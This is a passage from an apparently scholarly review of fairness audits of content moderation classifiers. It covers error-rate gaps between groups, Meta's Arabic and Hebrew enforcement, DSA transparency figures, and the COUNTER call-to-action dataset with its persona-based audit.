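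But both methods also increased the model's confidence in some of its mistakes. The share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4% with reweighting and 9.3% with Group DRO. These are 1, 19 and 17 comments out of about 183. A platform that automatically removed comments scoring above 0.9 would therefore have wrongly removed more comments with either of the supposedly fairer models. An auditor who used only BPSN AUC would have recommended these models, because AUC depends on the order of the scores and not on how many exceed a particular threshold.

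Group DRO also made deferral almost useless, since setting aside the model's least confident decisions no longer reduced the error rate. It removed the differences in calibration mainly by making the model badly calibrated for everyone. The study covers one small model, and its intervals don't include variation between training runs, which can change fairness gaps in toxicity classifiers.

### Meta's enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew

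Audits of deployed platforms have to consider more than one classifier's scores, because a company may not have an equivalent classifier for every language. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, examined how Meta moderated posts about the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. Meta commissioned the review and published it in September 2022.

BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more violating content in Hebrew. Meta's systems also detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Without a classifier there are no automated flags, so the automated FPR is zero and the FNR is 100%. BSR found unintended bias in the effects on Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no deliberate bias.

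Meta later built a Hebrew classifier, but in October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had not been using it on Instagram comments because there was not enough data. The newspaper also reported that Meta had temporarily lowered the certainty it required before hiding comments, from 80% to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories and to 40% for comments from elsewhere in the region. Even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, these thresholds would have held users in the Palestinian territories to a stricter standard than users elsewhere.

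In 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, used its automated systems more selectively and began to publish the precision of its removals. It gives only a worldwide figure for each platform, so the data can't show whether the difference between Arabic and Hebrew has narrowed. Even a breakdown by language would not reveal missed Hebrew posts, because precision covers only the posts that were removed.

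### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more detail. Article 15 requires the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation to be published, and Article 42 requires very large platforms to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. A standard template now includes accuracy, precision and recall (the TPR), with an explanation of how the platform calculated them. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

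Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Their overall figures look precise, but they can't all describe the same kind of test. If a platform's three figures come from one confusion matrix, they determine the base rate of its test data. Misses are *b* × (1 − TPR) of all posts, and wrongful flags are *b* × TPR × (1 − precision) / precision. Together they must equal 1 − accuracy, so

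*b* = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − TPR) + TPR × (1 − precision) / precision].

The last column below gives the result, with a range where rounding matters.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | TPR | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Below 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Below 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% |
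| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

YouTube's figures for user content give an accuracy of 98.9% and a TPR of 0.15%, which is close to how a filter that flags nothing would perform. For advertisements, YouTube reported a TPR of 99.96%. The two systems may do very different jobs, or YouTube may have counted missed content differently for each, so the figures alone don't prove that its moderation of user content fails.

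Snapchat reported a precision of 94%, a true positive rate of 95% and an accuracy of 84%. These figures can't come from a single confusion matrix, because that precision and true positive rate imply an accuracy of at least 88%. Snapchat may have combined results from several systems or tests.

TikTok's figures imply that nearly everything in the test set broke the rules, and that the system flagged more than 40% of the few harmless items. Those items were probably unusual (the system may already have removed them, for example), so this is weak evidence about the FPR for ordinary videos. But it shows that accuracy, precision and TPR can all exceed 90% while the FPR is very high. The template doesn't include the FPR, the rate that people who post harmless content most need to know.

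The breakdown by language is incomplete too. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages. X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, which mixes languages in countries that have more than one. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying in one passage that it reported figures for 22 languages and in another that it reported them by country.

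Social Media Today reports that Meta has since published its EU figures for the first half of 2026, when Facebook had 264 million active users there and Instagram had 297 million. Many of those people write in languages that the law doesn't cover. Arabic and Hebrew are not official EU languages, so even a complete report would not reveal the disparity that BSR found. A language breakdown also doesn't show how a platform treats different groups who write in the same language.

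### When accuracy means few successful complaints

The law also doesn't define "accuracy". Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that a platform could measure it by reviewing a sample of its decisions again, or by counting the decisions that users' complaints had not overturned. The second method takes less work, but rejecting more complaints raises the platform's measured accuracy.

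Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts from each of two groups, and 100 removals in each group are wrong. In the first group, 60 authors of wrongly removed posts complain, and in the second only 10 do. If the platform restores all the posts they complained about, its complaint-based accuracy is 94% for the first group and 99% for the second, but its precision is 90% for both. The second group appears to be treated better because its members complain less, although more of its harmless posts stay removed.

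Successful complaints establish a minimum number of mistakes, provided the platform was right to reverse those decisions. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* proposes comparing that minimum with an error target the platform sets in advance. If a platform promises that no more than 5% of removals will be wrong and then correctly reverses 6% of them, it has missed its target. The law doesn't require such a target. The researchers also warn that complaint counts can't measure discrimination, because they don't show how often each group's posts were at risk or how many wrongly treated people never complained.

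### Which gaps recur

The direction of a gap depends partly on what the auditor means by a group.

| Group in the audit | More wrongful flags | More misses |
|---|---|---|
| People mentioned or attacked, five commercial services | Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people | Disabled, Asian and Latino people; implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people |
| People named in identical sentences, four language models | Few clear gaps | Women; immigrants for one model |
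| Authors' dialect, in the study by Sap and colleagues | African American English | Not the main comparison |
| Language of posts, in BSR's review of Meta | Arabic | Hebrew |

The most consistent finding is that classifiers wrongly flag texts that name a minority. This happened in the first template tests, in the commercial services and in Surana's model, which also flagged too many texts that mention white people. The newer language models seem to do better, but the comparison doesn't measure progress because they were tested on easier sentences, and most had so few false positives that there was little room for a gap between groups.

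Misses vary more between audits. Hartmann and colleagues report that the services were most accurate for women, whereas the four language models missed hate against women more than hate against any other group. The audits tested different systems on different sentences and used different measures. Pinned AUC measures how well a classifier ranks texts, and a classifier can rank attacks on women correctly but still miss many of them because their scores fall just below the threshold. The pattern had exceptions even by pinned AUC. OpenAI's service, for example, had its lowest ToxiGen score, 82%, for women.

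The services flagged harmless texts that contained a word such as "gay" and missed hateful texts that attacked LGBTQIA+ people without naming them. Moving the threshold may not help, because it would reduce one of these errors and increase the other. To reduce both, a classifier has to depend less on identity words.

The lack of a classifier for a language can matter as much as the errors of an existing one. Meta missed more Hebrew content partly because it had no Hebrew classifier. The TikTok audit compared languages within a single system and found no significant gap in its small sample. A company that audits only its existing classifiers will overlook the languages for which it has none.

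## An audit of call-to-action detection

Researchers often compare error rates by group for hate speech and toxicity, but rarely for calls to action, texts that urge readers to do something. Here too, the two kinds of error harm different people. A missed call to violence leaves its targets at risk, while a false alarm can draw police attention to someone who only invited people to a peaceful march.

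### Why calls are hard to recognise

A call to violence and a call to vote can use the same words. "Make them pay on Sunday" could be about an election or an attack, and a reporter can quote it without calling for either. *Mobilizing the Trump Train* (2018) shows how hard it is to identify calls from their wording. The study used lists of action verbs to find 5,603 possible calls in a pro-Trump forum, and hired coders then checked whether each post tried to mobilise anyone. Two coders agreed on only 3,274 posts, or 58%. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, but 58% raw agreement on a yes-or-no question can't produce a kappa above about 0.29, so the reported figure is probably the raw share.

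*Overview of the GermEval 2025 Shared Task on Harmful Content Detection* (Felser, Spranger and Siegel, 2025) describes a competition to find calls to action in tweets from the network of a German right-wing extremist group. It defines a call to action as a command or request to perform a specific action, which may be a crime or a lawful demonstration. Even the best systems missed calls to action that described how someone ought to deal with a problem without telling anyone to do it.

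The winning system had a macro-F1 of 0.87. Its published averages fit only one confusion matrix, in which it found 223 calls to action, missed 66 (23%), wrongly flagged 71 other tweets and correctly passed 2,622. The test was easier than real use because the organisers dropped the 15% of tweets on which their four annotators reached no usable majority. If such tweets are more common in one group, dropping them could hide a gap between groups.

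### Other datasets and the groups they leave out

Political researchers have studied calls to action for longer than moderators have. In *Calls to Action on Social Media*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2019) studied posts from the Russian protests of 2011 to 2013 and found that the number of calls correlated moderately with attendance at rallies. A government could use the same method to find and suppress protesters, so both false alarms and correct detections could cause harm.

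Three later studies include some information about groups, but none reports error rates for calls by group. Achmann-Denkler, Haim and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Calls to Action in Multimodal Content*, studied Instagram posts and stories from Germany's 2021 election campaign. Their best model had a macro-F1 of 0.93 and found 81% of the calls. They report errors by type of text, and the model missed three of the four calls in spoken stories. They also used the model to compare parties, and estimated that 70% of the liberal FDP's posts contained a call, against 32% of the Social Democrats'. That comparison assumes that the model makes similar errors for every party, but the test set has about 54 calls, roughly seven for each of eight parties, which is too few to check that.

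*Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media* (Pera and Aiello, 2025) has a similar problem. Pera and Aiello classified Reddit comments as naming a problem, calling for action, stating an intention to act or reporting action, and found more of these comments in communities whose audiences were more female, older and more left-leaning. But the classifier's F1 for detecting any such comment was 0.51, and a higher false positive rate on the subjects those communities discuss could produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that their choice of forums may have skewed the training data towards left-leaning language.

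*Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (Pérez, Luque and colleagues, 2022) comes closer, because its dataset records which group each hateful comment attacked. The dataset contains 56,869 replies to Argentine news stories. Annotators marked 722 calls to action against criminals and 674 that were racist, but only 11 against LGBTI people and four against disabled people. The test set holds about a fifth of the comments, so it probably contains two or three calls against LGBTI people and perhaps one against disabled people. The paper reports a separate F1 for detecting hate against each group, but only one for all calls to action. That F1 rose from 65.1 to 68.5 when the model could also read the news outlet's tweet, which is further evidence that the words of a call are often not enough to identify it.

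The German competition could eventually fill part of this gap, since Paul (2026), in *KONVENS 2026*, announces a second edition that again includes calls to action. The first edition published only each tweet's text and an identifier, with no information about who wrote it.

### The COUNTER dataset

Riabi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Dataset Creation*, measured gaps between groups. They released COUNTER, a dataset of radical posts labelled for "calls for action". A contractor used keywords to collect 2,650 posts in English, 2,650 in French and 2,499 in Arabic from Facebook, Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and 4chan. Most of the English and French posts are far-right, while most of the Arabic ones are jihadist.

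The contractor rated how strongly each post motivates readers to take specific actions, using five levels from "negative" to "very high", coded 0 to 4 in the experiments. The levels do not measure whether the appeal is lawful, so a forceful invitation to a march could score higher than a vague threat. A separate radicalisation scale has a top level for calls to violence against others.

Riabi and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-T, a multilingual language model whose developers had adapted it to social media using 200 million tweets. They used about 70% of the posts for training, 10% for choosing the best version and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Macro-F1 was 64.6 for English, 65.7 for French and 59.4 for Arabic. Macro-F1 gives every level equal weight, so poor performance on the rare high levels lowers it as much as poor performance on the common low ones.

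A version with a shared network and a separate final layer for each language scored 66.7, 68.8 and 59.5. The French improvement is about 1.9 times its standard error across seeds and the English one about 1.0 times, so five runs are too few to confirm either. The Arabic posts differ from the others in ideology as well as language, and the results don't separate the two, so the lower Arabic score doesn't show that the model treats Arabic speakers worse.

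### Near misses and distant ones

The size of a mistake matters when the levels are ordered. Rating a level 4 call as level 3 is usually a smaller error than rating it as no call, but accuracy counts both as one mistake. Suppose two groups, P and Q, have 200 posts each, with the same number at every level. Rows show the labelled level and columns show the predicted level.

| Group P | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
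|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (no call) | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 6 | 28 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Level 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

| Group Q | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (no call) | 90 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 1 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
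| Level 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The diagonals are identical, so the model classifies 154 of 200 posts correctly in each group. Its mistakes are all off by one level in P and by at least two in Q.

| Measure | Group P | Group Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 77% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Mean absolute error, in levels | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Posts at levels 3–4 rated as no call | 0 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
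| Posts with no call rated at levels 3–4 | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

Macro-F1 is slightly higher for Q, the group with the worse mistakes. Q's errors fall into only three columns, which leaves levels 1 and 2 with perfect precision. An auditor who compares groups by macro-F1, as Riabi and colleagues do, could therefore conclude that the model works better for Q.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and labelled levels, and it differs clearly between the two groups. It weights every step equally, but a platform may consider some steps more serious than others. If the platform removes posts at level 3 and above, errors that cross this threshold matter most. The model misses 4 of P's 30 removable posts and 12 of Q's, and wrongly removes 6 of P's other 170 posts and 22 of Q's. The auditor should also count overestimates and underestimates separately, because they nearly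 cancel out when averaged in both groups.

### Classification or regression

Riabi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the levels. The classification model treats them as five unrelated classes. The regression model predicts a number, and training minimises its mean absolute error. They rounded the regression model's predictions to the nearest level to calculate macro-F1.

| Language | Macro-F1, classification | Macro-F1, regression | Spearman, classification | Spearman, regression |
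|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.6 | 56.2 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| French | 65.7 | 53.2 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | 59.4 | 49.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The classification model was better at choosing the exact level, while the regression model was slightly better at ranking posts. The models differ more clearly in the published matrices for each language, where nearly all of the regression model's mistakes were between neighbouring levels, while the classification model sometimes confused distant ones. Both had trouble with the higher levels.

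A post whose level is uncertain shows why this happens. Suppose it has a 40% chance of being level 0, a 25% chance of being level 2 and a 35% chance of being level 4. A classification model picks level 0, the most likely answer, and has a 35% chance of being four levels off. A model trained to minimise mean absolute error favours the median, level 2. That answer has only a 25% chance of being exactly right, but it is never more than two levels off.

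The Spearman figures are weaker evidence for regression. Spearman correlation compares only the order of posts, so a model whose unrounded predictions were half the true levels would have a perfect correlation while underrating every call. The differences of 0.02 to 0.05 are also close to the variation between seeds. And a smaller error doesn't always help. A platform that removes posts at level 3 and above will leave up a level 4 call whether the model rates it 0 or 2.

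### Posts by invented authors

COUNTER contains almost no information about the people who wrote its posts. To compare demographic groups, Riabi and colleagues invented personas and asked a language model to write posts for them. Each persona could include a gender, age, ethnicity, nationality, place of residence, religion, political view, job, income, interests and style of writing. They created some basic personas, then changed a few details to make variations. They generated the posts with Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, an open model whose developers had removed refusals from its training data.

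The two linguists who had relabelled part of COUNTER also labelled the generated posts. They reported that the posts generally matched the profiles but sometimes relied on stereotyped keywords, and that the model had difficulty varying its writing by age. A classifier's errors on such posts may therefore reflect how a language model imitates a group more than how members of that group write.

Riabi and colleagues then ran XLM-T on the generated posts and measured the gaps with Fairlearn. The table also lists the number of values each attribute has in their breakdown of the personas, counting "not specified" as a value.

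| Attribute | English values | English parity gap | English odds gap | French values | French parity gap | French odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of living | 12 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Ethnicity | 11 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Religion | 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Political view | 6 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Age | 6 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
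| Gender | 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Job | 6 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Nationality | 14 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

They conclude that the model may be relatively fair in its selection rates but does less well at keeping error rates equal. They also conclude that it is most consistent for gender and political view, and that it generally has more fairness problems in French than in English.

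### What a false positive means here

Computing these gaps requires a yes-or-no decision, so Riabi and colleagues treated level 0, no call, as the positive outcome. This makes sense for the people who wrote the posts, since they benefit when the classifier finds no call. But it reverses the usual meaning of the error rates in moderation. The true positive rate is the share of posts without a call that the model correctly clears, and a false positive is a call that the model misses.

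The true positive rate is 90% in both group P and group Q. The false positive rate is 6% in P and 24% in Q, because the model rates 6 of P's 100 calls and 24 of Q's 100 as no call. The odds gap is 0.18. It would be the same if all the missed calls were at level 1, since the calculation doesn't use the strength of a call.

The published odds gap is the larger of the two gaps, but the paper doesn't say which one that is. The figure of 0.68 for English ethnicity could mean that the model clears 95% of one group's harmless posts and 27% of another's, which would be a reason to protect the second group from false alarms. It could also mean that the model misses 5% of one group's calls to action and 73% of another's, which would be a reason to catch more of the second group's calls. The paper includes confusion matrices for the generated posts, averaged over five seeds, but only one for each model,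 with no breakdown by group. Readers can't tell from them which explanation is right, or whether the gaps changed direction between runs.

### Why the odds gaps are larger

The odds gap exceeds the parity gap in 13 of the 16 comparisons. This is partly arithmetic, because the parity gap can't be larger when groups have equal base rates. In P and Q, for example, half the posts contain no call, so the odds gap of 0.18 becomes a parity gap of 0.09. The exceptions are English gender, English political view and French ethnicity, where base rates must differ between the groups. This limit therefore doesn't strictly apply to them, and it may not apply to other attributes either.

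Noise also raises the odds gap more than the parity gap, because the parity gap uses all of a group's posts, while each half of the odds gap uses only those with a call or only those without one. The difference between the two columns is therefore poor evidence that the model is fairer in its selection rates than in its errors.

### How much of the gap could be chance

The attributes with the most values tend to have the largest gaps. The rank correlation between the number of values and the parity gap is 0.91 in English and 0.85 in French. Real differences between groups could produce this pattern, but so could chance, which inflates the largest gap when there are many small groups.

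Some of the groups seem to be tiny. Every share in the English breakdown is a whole percentage and every share in the French one is an even number, which suggests about 100 English personas and 50 French ones. If so, the African American group, at 1%, is a single persona. The breakdown also splits some groups that belong together, such as "Islam" and "Muslim", or "European" and "Caucasian".

The published example asks the language model for ten posts by one persona. Suppose all 100 English personas wrote ten posts each, and XLM-T rated half of the posts as no call regardless of ethnicity. Chance alone would still produce an average gap of about 0.24 between the highest and lowest of the 11 ethnic groups, and about 0.03 between men and women.

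That calculation treats the posts as independent. Ten posts by one persona share the same politics and interests, so they probably resemble each other. If the model's decisions on posts by the same persona have a correlation of 0.3, the average gaps expected by chance rise to about 0.46 for ethnicity and 0.05 for gender. The published gaps are 0.46 and 0.06. The close match depends on assumed figures and doesn't prove that the model treats ethnic groups alike. But without the number of personas and an interval for each gap, the results can't support the claim that the model is less fair by ethnicity than by gender.

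The comparison between languages has the same weakness. French has half as many personas, so its gaps would be larger by chance. The average French parity gap is larger, at 0.36 against 0.30, but the average odds gap is slightly smaller, at 0.40 against 0.43.

### Group and ideology vary together

Even a gap too large to be chance might have a cause other than demographics. The personas' political views and interests influence what they write, and the design doesn't balance them across groups. One religion value in the English profiles was "Islam (Jihadism)", which combines a faith with an ideology. XLM-T was trained on mostly far-right English posts, so it may misjudge jihadist posts whoever writes them. The audit would record those mistakes as a gap between religions.

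Some combinations are also hard to believe, such as the published example of a Jewish woman who supports a white supremacist group. A classifier's errors on her posts are weak evidence of how it classifies posts by Jewish women in general.

The variations on each profile could have helped control for ideology, because they include pairs of personas that differ only in ethnicity. But the published gaps pool all the personas with a given attribute. Even matched pairs would need many posts each, because a language model writes different text every time and some of the difference would be random.

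### Whose labels the model failed to match

COUNTER's labels are uncertain enough to change any of these rates. For the real posts, Riabi and colleagues compared the contractor's labels with those of the two linguists. Fleiss' kappa for calls was 0.43 on 2,624 French posts and only 0.13 on 921 English ones. The English figure is well below the 0.39 for the German competition's annotators, but those annotators judged only whether a tweet contained a call, not how strong it was.

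The low figure doesn't prove that the contractor was wrong, because the contractor followed fixed guidelines while Riabi and colleagues encouraged the linguists to use their own judgement. Standard kappa also counts a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 as heavily as one between 0 and 4. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for neighbouring levels, would show whether the annotators disagreed about whether there was a call or only about how strong it was.

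The French model trained on the contractor's labels scored 65.7 against the contractor's test labels. Its score fell to 52.6 against the majority label of the three annotators, and to 50.3 against labels from MACE, a statistical method that estimates how reliable each annotator is. The model and the posts were the same, so the drop of up to 15 points came from the change of labels. Replacing XLM-T with the weakest of the three models tested lowered the score by only 6 points.

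XLM-T had learned the contractor's standard, but the linguists labelled the generated posts in the persona audit, so some of its apparent mistakes must be cases where the linguists would have disagreed with the contractor too. If they disagreed more often about one ideology or style of writing, the audit would show a gap that better training on the contractor's labels couldn't remove. The linguists also disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 on generated English posts and 0.47 on French ones.

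### What a sound rerun would publish

Anyone who reruns the audit should publish a five-by-five matrix of counts for every group in every run, with a separate set of matrices for each annotator's labels. The eight English attributes have 67 values in total, so five seeds would produce 335 matrices per set, which would fit in one small data file.

The researchers could estimate the gap that chance would produce by shuffling an attribute among the personas, recalculating the largest gap, and repeating this a thousand times. All of a persona's posts must get the same shuffled value, because they aren't independent. Shuffling only among personas with the same political view would also control for ideology. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

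The personas should come in matched sets that differ in one attribute, with equal numbers in each group. Detecting a difference between missed-call rates of 20% and 30% takes about 290 independent calls per group. If each persona contributes five calls with a correlation of 0.3 between them, it takes about 640 calls from 128 personas per group. One call from each of 290 personas would provide as much information with less than half the labelling. Reducing the labelling matters because the linguists' annotation for COUNTER took 12 person-months and cost €72,000, and the violent posts affected the annotators' well-being.
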